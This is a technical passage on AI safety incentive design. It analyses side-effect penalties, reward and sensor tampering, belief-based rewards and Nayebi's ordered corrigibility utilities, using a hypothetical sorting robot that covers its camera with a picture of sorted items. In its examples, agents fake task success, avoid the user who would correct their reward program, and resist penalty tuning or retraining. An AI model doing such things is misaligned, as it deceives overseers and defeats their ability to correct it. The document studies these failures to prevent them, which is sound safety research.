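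In the diamonds gridworld, even a penalty that counts every fake may not help. Suppose the agent gets the same reward for each diamond it sees in the goal area, and the same penalty for each object it moves and each fake it adds. Ignoring the time each takes, adding a fake gives the same net reward as moving the real diamond. But there is only one real diamond, and the agent can keep adding fakes. Any penalty weight low enough to make moving the diamond worthwhile also makes adding more fakes worthwhile, so the agent never just moves the real diamond.

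If the arrow into the penalty comes from the camera's image instead of the lens, covering the lens can lower the penalty, as it did when the robot hid a broken vase behind its picture. There is still a path from the decision through the lens to the penalty, $D \to \Theta \to O \to P$. The path criterion treats the two arrows alike because it ignores whether an effect is positive or negative.

A penalty can sometimes deter tampering without depending on the link. If the robot keeps its picture in a drawer and the penalty depends on the drawer's contents, the robot is penalized for taking the picture out. This protection lasts only until the robot finds another picture. Here the drawer's contents act as a proxy for the link, but a proxy can also weaken a safeguard. Carey and colleagues warn that removing an incentive to control one variable has little practical value if a second variable acts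 as its proxy, because an incentive to control the second can lead to the same decisions.

### Where the baseline enters the diagram

The diagram needs a separate node for the baseline. Carey draws this as a twin graph, with one copy of the world under the agent's policy and another under a baseline policy. The two copies share starting conditions and chance events, and the penalty node depends on both copies.

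With an inaction baseline, no arrow leads from the agent's actual decisions into the baseline copy. The criterion then rules out any control incentive on the baseline, provided the agent can't tamper with the model or data that the program uses to estimate the baseline.

With the stepwise inaction baseline, an early action can reach a later penalty along the path

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to B_3 \to P_3$$

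where $B_3$ is the baseline at step 3. The robot that winds up a mechanical arm to cover the lens later makes use of a path like this one to avoid the penalty. A designer who drew the diagram could find this weakness without calculating a single penalty, though she couldn't tell from it whether the robot would exploit it.

Carey also points out that nobody can observe the baseline copy. The designer has to know what would have happened in a world that never existed. Carey suggests comparing probability distributions instead, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Experiments can measure how often a lens is covered under each policy, but matching frequencies can hide tampering. Suppose that without the robot, a coat falls over the lens in one run out of ten. If the robot moved the coat aside in that run and covered the lens itself in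 another, the frequency would still be one in ten. The divergence would be zero, although comparing individual runs would show a difference in two of them.

### Effects the agent needs and effects it merely causes

An instrumental control incentive covers only influence that serves the agent's total. Armstrong and Gorman criticized the concept in *Counterfactual control incentives*. In reply, one of the researchers who devised it agreed that an agent may still change a variable as a side effect when it has no such incentive. The researchers had added the word "instrumental" to make this distinction. Armstrong thought there was a further danger, that when two variables carry overlapping information, an agent can learn to behave as though it were deliberately manipulating the one that was supposed to be safe.

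Carey introduced impact incentives to cover both kinds of influence. An agent has an impact incentive on a variable $W$ if every optimal policy $\pi$ moves $W$ far enough from where a baseline policy $\pi'$ would have left it:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(W^{\pi}, W^{\pi'})\big] > c$$

Here $W^{\pi}$ and $W^{\pi'}$ are the values of $W$ under the two policies, $\delta$ is a measure of distance, and $c$ is a threshold. The path criterion is correspondingly looser. The decision must be able to affect both $W$ and some utility node, but it can do so along separate paths. If the decision affected no utility node, every policy would be optimal, including the baseline, so the agent would have no reason to change $W$.

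In the sorting robot's diagram, one path runs from the decision to the vase, and another runs from the decision through the time saved to the reward. If someone restored the vase and changed nothing else, the robot would keep its extra point, so the broken vase is only a side effect of its decision. At low penalty weights, the robot has an impact incentive on the vase, but no instrumental control incentive unless the penalty depends on the vase.

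The tampering robot needs the lens to be covered, since restoring the lens at a weight of 4 reduces its total to zero. The robot also meets a formal definition of intent that Carey discusses, under which an agent intends to influence a variable if a worse plan would have done just as well with that influence guaranteed. Here the worse plan is doing nothing, which would be as good as tampering if the picture were certain to be on the lens anyway.

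*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) makes a related distinction between methods that stop an agent from using part of the world as a means to an end and methods that only try to avoid changing it. Side-effect penalties are in the second group. They can heavily penalize a change to the lens, but the change would still be useful to the agent.

### Exempting the effects a goal requires

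Krakovna defines a side effect as an impact the objective doesn't require, which suggests a penalty that exempts whatever the agent needs for its goal. If the goal is the observed reward, this penalty also exempts tampering, because a robot that tampers needs the lens covered to get its reward, just as a robot that does its job needs the items sorted.

To test this argument, suppose the penalty is $0.25\lambda$ for each changed feature, and the features are the three items, the lens, and the vase. Careful sorting earns 10 points, sorting that breaks the vase earns 11, and the picture earns 9. In the last column, a better fake replaces the picture. It earns 12 and also changes only the lens.

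| What incurs a penalty | With the 9-point picture | With the 12-point fake |
|---|---|---|
| Every change | Breaks the vase below 2.67, then fakes up to 36 | Fakes up to 48 |
| Only changes the observed reward doesn't need (the vase) | Sorts carefully above 4 | Fakes at every weight |
| All changes except those the intended task needs (the vase and the lens) | Sorts carefully above 4 | Fakes up to 8, then sorts carefully |

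The exemption allows tampering, but it isn't always worse than penalizing every change. A penalty on every change makes the robot switch from honest sorting to the picture, which earns 9 points. If both are exempt, the robot sorts honestly because that earns 10 points. The penalty with the exemption can then deal with the vase, which the general penalty never does.

With the 12-point fake, the exemption removes the only deterrent to tampering. The general penalty stops the robot from tampering at weights above 48, but it never makes the robot sort. Only the penalty in the last row can do that, and the designer has to specify which changes belong to the intended task. She can't work that out from the observed reward, because the reward also depends on the lens.

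The exemption would also have to be based on the reward *before* the penalty. Carey points out that adding an impact measure gives an agent an instrumental control incentive on the variable the measure covers. Once the robot loses points for breaking the vase, the vase affects its total reward, so the robot has a reason to control it. A program that exempted every variable with a control incentive under the penalized total could then exempt the vase because the penalty covers it.

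Even before a penalty is added, whether an effect is instrumental (needed for the agent's objective) or a side effect can depend on how someone draws the diagram. Carey's example, credited to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is an agent that uses Q-learning, a method that learns a score for each action in each state and picks the action with the highest score. If the diagram treats the reward as the agent's objective, changing the state is instrumental, because the action affects the next state, which affects the reward. But someone could draw the same machine with the part that picks actions as the agent and the learned score as its objective. The effect on the next state is then a side effect, because the score depends only on the current state and the action.

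The same redrawing would reclassify tampering. Suppose the sorting robot has learned from the camera that covering the lens scores 9. In a diagram where the robot maximizes that score, the covered lens is not on any path to utility, so an exemption for needed effects would no longer apply to it. The sorted items would lose their exemption for the same reason. The robot would then be penalized for every change and would again have a reason to prefer the picture.

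Carey recommends an impact measure when the designer knows how a variable should behave and wants to prevent any drift, including drift the agent didn't cause. A camera lens seems to fit, since it should stay clear. If the baseline is a clear lens, a robot penalized for any departure from it has a reason to remove a coat that someone else has hung over the lens, and not to cover the lens with a picture itself. If the baseline is the lens as the robot found it, and it was dirty, the robot has a reason to stop the technician from cleaning it.

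## Pairing a penalty with a reward that tampering cannot raise

With a penalty on the lens, the picture still earns the robot 9 points, so the penalty has to be larger than that. A designer can instead change the reward so that the picture earns nothing. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* gives the example of an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns 1 point and a short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent can push the person into a river. A penalty for pushing works only if it exceeds 9 points, so the designer has to know roughly how much the agent gains by pushing. Alternatively, she can score every plan as though the person stayed on the path. The short route then earns nothing, so the agent gains nothing by clearing it.

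Everitt and colleagues analyse three designs that remove the gain from tampering. In the first, the agent judges future states by its current reward function, which protects the reward program. The other two protect the program's input by computing the reward from either the whole history of actions and observations or the agent's beliefs about the world.

### Judging the future by the current reward function

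Suppose an agent is planning at step $k$ of an episode that ends at step $m$. A standard agent maximizes the expected value of the first sum below. Under current-reward-function evaluation, which Everitt and colleagues trace to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2007, it maximizes the second:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\, \Theta_t) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\, \Theta_k)$$

Here $S_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $\Theta_t$ is the reward program in use at that step. A standard agent can increase its total by installing a program that gives higher rewards. The second sum uses today's program to score every future state, so changing the program later does not increase the total.

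The agent's goal can now change from one step to the next, and two versions of the design handle this differently. One takes into account that its future self may follow another program, while the other plans as if today's program will always apply. Everitt and colleagues compare them in a gridworld where the agent is meant to gather diamonds but the program mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting the user's square corrects the program, and two other squares let the agent set the values of rocks and diamonds itself. A standard agent makes both valuable and collects both. The version that anticipates changes avoids the user and gathers rocks, because a corrected program would stop it from doing so. The other version neither avoids the user nor alters the values, and it ends up gathering diamonds.

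These results assume that the program affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other parties can inspect the program, for example, an agent might rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate. The results also assume that the reward depends on the state and not on which program is in force later. The version that anticipates changes also assumes that the program carries no information about how the world will develop.

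Adding a side-effect penalty to this design creates two complications. (These and the later results for the sorting robot follow from the published definitions, not from experiments.) Because the penalty is part of the reward program, the agent no longer gains by setting $\lambda$ to zero. But designers tune $\lambda$ by lowering it, and an agent that anticipates changes has a reason to resist, because the plans it would follow afterwards score worse under the current weight. The penalty can also violate the assumption about later programs. If it counts changes to the reward program as impact and uses a starting-state baseline, the agent is penalized when the designer corrects the program. An inaction baseline avoids this because it already includes her correction.

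Current-reward-function evaluation does not stop the sorting robot from using its picture. The picture does not change the reward program, and the current program would give the maximum reward for a camera image of sorted items.

### Rewards computed from the whole history

A reward function that receives the agent's full record of actions and observations can check which policy the agent has followed and reward only a policy that does the task. Everitt and colleagues show that such a function exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably completes the task. In their gridworld with fake diamonds, it would reward the agent for moving one step up and one step right and then stopping.

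They say this solution may be impractical. A designer who could write down the right policy would find it easier to program the agent to follow it. She needs a function that identifies success however the agent achieves it, which is difficult when the agent can influence the function's inputs. A history-based reward also gives no protection against reward-function tampering, because once the original program has been replaced, it can no longer lower the agent's reward.

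The program could give the sorting robot 10 points only if the robot walks around the vase, sorts the items and never touches the lens. The penalty would then be unnecessary, and a penalty weight above 13.3 would stop the robot from sorting at all.

### Rewards computed from the agent's beliefs

An agent that plans ahead usually has a model of the world, which it updates from its observations. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed computing reward from that model. He compares this to how he cares about his dogs. When they are out of sight, he uses his beliefs about them to judge whether they are happy, and he would avoid a delusion that made those beliefs inaccurate.

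If the reward depends on a single yes-or-no fact $s$, such as whether the items are sorted, Hibbard's formula becomes

$$u(h) = P(s=\text{true}\mid h,q)\,u(\text{true}) + P(s=\text{false}\mid h,q)\,u(\text{false})$$

where

- $h$ is the history of the agent's actions and observations;
- $q$ is the model it has learned;
- $u(\text{true})$ and $u(\text{false})$ are the rewards for the two cases.

The history includes the agent's own actions, so when the sorting robot sticks a picture over the lens, its model treats the picture as the cause of the new image. The estimated probability that the items are sorted stays near zero.

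The designer has to write the reward function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard suggests describing the relevant objects in text, images or other data and letting the agent match the description to structures in its model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. He gives two worked examples but no general proof. Everitt and Hutter add that a good reward function may be very hard to write for an opaque model such as a neural network. They also show that a reward based on the state of the world can still favour tampering if that state includes the sensor and the function rewards the sensor's reading.

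Even a good description can fail to match how the agent's model represents its beliefs. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one model represents 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would encourage the opposite behaviour under the second. An agent that anticipates such changes in representation may therefore try to preserve its model, which could mean resisting further training. An agent that ignores them has no such reason, provided the reward function stays fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. But it may still seek out beliefs to which the function assigns the wrong reward.

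The model must also learn to keep track of the task. If training rewards it only for predicting observations, it will represent the items only if some future observation could reveal them. In the gridworld with fake diamonds, the agent can clear its view again, so the real diamonds still matter for prediction. The same is true of items hidden by a removable picture, but it might not be if the picture were permanent and the robot had no other sensor that could detect them. Belief-based rewards are therefore well suited to the removable picture, which undiscounted relative reachability doesn't penalize at all.

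Everitt and colleagues combine belief-based rewards with the version of current-reward-function evaluation that ignores changes to the reward function. Under their assumptions, the resulting agent gains nothing from either kind of tampering. They leave building and testing a practical algorithm to future work. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) applies a related idea to training, using a measure that depends on the state of the person receiving care, not on reports about it. One of its theorems gives the share of report-based signal that this measure can tolerate. The paper leaves open whether a large model forms a suitable internal description of that person.

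### The sorting robot with a belief-based reward

Suppose the robot's reward is 10 times the probability its model gives to the items being sorted, plus 1 point if it saves time by knocking over the vase while it sorts. The five features are the three items, the lens and the vase, and each one that changes adds 0.25 to the impact.

| Plan | Reward | Impact | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 8 | Total at λ = 20 |
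|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort and break the vase | 11 | 1 | 10 | 3 | −9 |
| Sort carefully | 10 | 0.75 | 9.25 | 4 | −5 |
| Use the picture | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −2 | −5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Using the picture scores lower than doing nothing at every positive penalty weight. The penalty can therefore work as intended, and at weights from 4 to 13.3 the robot sorts without breaking the vase. If a designer starts with a high weight and lowers it, the robot goes from doing nothing to sorting carefully.

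The new reward doesn't correct other faults in a penalty. The next table compares three impact measures when the picture is permanent. The reward function might misread the robot's beliefs and treat the picture as giving some probability that the items are sorted. The last column shows the probability above which the robot uses the picture at some penalty weights.

| Impact measure | Careful sorting, camera-based reward | Careful sorting, belief-based reward | Credit at which the picture becomes attractive |
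|---|---|---|---|
| Share of features changed | Never | 4 to 13.3 | 33% |
| Relative reachability | Never | Never | 59% |
| Random auxiliary rewards | Never | 7.5 to 59 | 17% |

The last column follows from the reward-to-impact rule, because a fake with little measured impact needs only a little reward to have the highest ratio. Random auxiliary rewards give the widest range of penalty weights for careful sorting but tolerate the least error in reading the robot's beliefs. With a removable picture and undiscounted relative reachability, the tolerance is zero. If the reward function assigned that picture even a 1% chance of sorted items, the robot would use it at every penalty weight too high for sorting.

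### Repairs that the penalty deters

An agent with a belief-based reward benefits from accurate sensors, but the penalty can stop it from repairing them. Suppose the robot's lens starts out dirty. In one run out of ten, an item slips out of place after sorting, and the robot can notice and fix this only if the lens is clean. The robot then earns 9 on average if it sorts with the dirty lens, and 10 if it wipes the lens first.

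Wiping the lens and breaking the vase each gain the robot 1 point and change one feature. At weights below 4 the robot does both, and at weights above 4 it does neither, so no weight makes it wipe the lens and spare the vase. Changing the baseline doesn't help, because the lens would have stayed dirty if the robot had done nothing.

A different reward rule can help. Everitt and colleagues point out that a reward function can give reward only when the task is clearly complete. Suppose the program gives the 10 points only if the robot is at least 95% confident that the items are sorted. Sorting with a dirty lens leaves the robot 90% confident, so it gets no points for the items. Under this rule, the robot wipes the lens and sorts carefully at weights from 4 to 10.

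### Nayebi's ordered utilities

So far the penalty has traded off against the task. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, puts low impact strictly above the task instead. A corrigible agent is one that lets people shut it down or correct it. Nayebi's agent has five utilities, in this order of priority:

1. deference, which means waiting for human approval before acting;
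2. preserving access to the off switch;
3. truthfulness;
4. low impact;
5. the task.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also proposes strictly ordered utilities for the shutdown problem. Earlier work relied on an agent being unsure of its own utility function, so that it would treat a shutdown command as information. *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes that Nayebi's approach doesn't need this uncertainty.

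The low-impact utility adapts the attainable-utility penalty to an agent that can't observe the whole state:

$$U_4 = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{S\sim b_\varnothing}[u_i(S)] - \mathbb{E}_{S\sim b'}[u_i(S)]\,\Big|$$

where

- $u_1,\dots,u_k$ are auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1;
- $b'$ is the agent's belief about the next state, given its action and the human's reply;
- $b_\varnothing$ is the belief it uses for doing nothing.

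The original penalty compares how much auxiliary reward the agent could go on to earn after acting and after doing nothing. This penalty scores the next state directly, so it detects a loss of ability only if an auxiliary reward measures that ability. In the 2025 version, the baseline for doing nothing is an unchanged world, so if a technician were about to clean the lens, that change would count against the agent. Nayebi's 2026 version corrects this by predicting how the world would change without the agent. It also adds an auxiliary reward for leaving the agent's own set of utilities unchanged, to guard against reward-function tampering.

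The agent maximizes a weighted sum of the five utilities, and large gaps between the weights enforce the order. For low impact and the task, the condition is

$$\alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5$$

where $\alpha_4$ and $\alpha_5$ are their weights and $B$ is the largest size of the task utility. For the proof to work, $|c_{\min}|$ has to be the smallest non-zero impact that any option can have. Nayebi proves that, under these gaps, every optimal policy in a one-round game waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells no lies and has zero measured impact. Only then does it maximize the task utility. The proof replaces any message that leads to some impact with a truthful one that leads to none, so it assumes that such a message exists.

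For the sorting robot, this assumption fails whenever the approved job itself counts as impact. Without the vase, the three items and the lens give 16 possible states. If each state has one auxiliary reward, for whether it is still reachable, and sorting all three items is a single action, the impact figures are those of relative reachability. The table assumes that the robot waits, says nothing, and receives approval for whichever plan it proposes.

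| Utility, in order of priority | Sort | Removable picture | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Access to the off switch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Low impact | −0.875 | 0 | 0 |
| Task, judged by the camera | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Task, judged by the true state | 10 | 0 | 0 |

If the camera measures task success, the robot uses the picture. The smallest non-zero impact here is 0.5, so the ordering has the same effect as a penalty weight above 40. Sorting stops being worthwhile at a weight of 11.4, but using the removable picture remains worthwhile at any weight.

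None of the higher-ranked utilities alone stops the robot from covering the lens with the picture. A truthful robot cannot say that the items are sorted, but it can stay silent, and Nayebi acknowledges that a truthful message can leave out crucial information. A deferential robot lets a person veto the picture, but she can use that veto only if she knows what the robot is about to do. If she asked whether anything would cover the lens, a truthful robot could not give a false answer.

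Nayebi defines the task utility on the true state, so the picture earns zero, no better than doing nothing, and the robot has no reason to fake. But the robot still won't sort, because sorting has an impact and keeping impact low takes priority over the task. For language models, Nayebi also suggests using an ordinary reward learned from human or AI feedback as the task utility. If the evaluators could see only the camera's image, that reward would make the picture worth 9 again.

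The ordering can work if the designer chooses auxiliary rewards that honest sorting leaves unchanged. These rewards could protect the off switch, the agent's utilities, the vase and the camera's ability to photograph parcels. Sorting would then have no measured impact, but a permanent picture or a broken vase would have some. The low-impact utility would in effect be a list of things to protect. It would still miss the removable picture, which is worthless only because of how the task is defined.

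Nayebi extends the guarantee to several rounds and to imperfectly learned utilities, but only under strict conditions. If the rewards are not clipped, the agent's discount factor must be below one-third even in the most favourable case, and below 0.2 for the sorting robot, whose smallest impact is 0.5. The bound on the probability of failure grows in proportion to the learning and planning errors, but exponentially with the number of rounds. At a discount factor of 0.3, ten rounds multiply the errors by about 73,000, and the bound also includes a further factor that depends on the weights.

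A commenter on Nayebi's forum summary, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, objected that an agent with strict priorities would in practice consider only its top priority unless it could be certain of the outcome. Nayebi replied that the four safety utilities are one-step tests and don't depend on long-range predictions. That answers the objection, but a one-step test can miss delayed tampering. For example, an agent could wind up a mechanical arm that will swing a picture over the camera lens several steps later, and the test can miss this unless an auxiliary reward changes when the arm is wound up.

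### Charging for influence on the sensor

A designer who keeps the camera-based reward can add a separate penalty $c$ for covering the lens, much like Metoyer's penalty for pressing the reset button. This comes on top of the general penalty of 0.25 for each changed feature, so the robot earns $9 - 0.25\lambda - c$ by covering the lens with a picture. For the robot to keep sorting carefully at every $\lambda$ from 4 to 13.3, $c$ must be at least 5.7. If a better fake earns 12 points before penalties instead of 9, $c$ must be at least 8.7. The designer therefore needs an upper limit on what any fake could earn, which she doesn't need with a belief-based reward.

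She also has to identify the sensor link and specify its acceptable range, so that the penalty applies to covering the lens but not to turning the camera. Something other than the camera has to detect the change. She then has to decide whether to penalize the robot for touching the lens or for leaving it in bad condition. A penalty for touching it makes the robot even less likely to wipe off dirt. If she instead combines the belief-based reward, without the 95% threshold, with a penalty of 6 whenever the lens ends up dirty or covered, the robot from the earlier example wipes the lens and sorts carefully at weights from 4 to 13.3.

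Everitt and Hutter try to avoid having to identify the sensor. They argue that it is hard to tell from an opaque model whether an agent believes it has modified its sensors. For each action, their agent predicts both the reward it will observe and the reward an accurate sensor would report, given the agent's beliefs about the true goal. It may take only actions for which the two predictions agree. After putting up the picture, the sorting robot would expect a reading of "sorted" 90% of the time, but an accurate camera would almost never give that reading, so the rule forbids putting up the picture.

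An agent under this rule provably maximizes its best estimate of the true utility and gains nothing by corrupting the evidence. In a toy world with 20 states, a standard agent always chose a state whose corrupted sensor reported the maximum reward. Under most settings, the rule restricted the agent that followed it to states with uncorrupted sensors. The result covers a single action and a single reward, and the designer has to supply a few states where she knows the sensor is uncorrupted. Two well-chosen states were enough in the experiment. The rule can still allow some corruption, such as a sensor stuck at zero in a state where an uncorrupted one would also read zero.

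The scoring method from the ice-cream example needs no penalty, but the designer has to mark the lens as "delicate", meaning hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate. She then scores each plan as though the robot had no influence on the lens. The picture earns zero, because a clear lens would show unsorted items. She also needs a causal diagram and an estimate of how the lens would change without the robot's influence. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* shows that experiments generally can't measure the required effects over more than one step, although a simulation can compute them.

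With this method, the agent has no reason to create a fake, but it still has a reason to exploit one that already exists. In the ice-cream example, if the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short route. If someone else has already put a picture of sorted items over the lens, the sorting robot earns 9 points for doing nothing and 10 for sorting. It would sort only at penalty weights below 1.33, whereas a robot with a belief-based reward would sort at weights up to 13.3.

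The agent may also damage the delicate variable by accident. In a simulated content recommender, the method slowed the drift in users' preferences without reducing accuracy, but they still drifted, as they did even under random recommendations. A side-effect penalty on the lens helps prevent this kind of careless damage. If the robot could save half a point of effort by dropping a cloth over the lens, a weight above 2 would prevent it, because covering the lens no longer earns any reward in itself.
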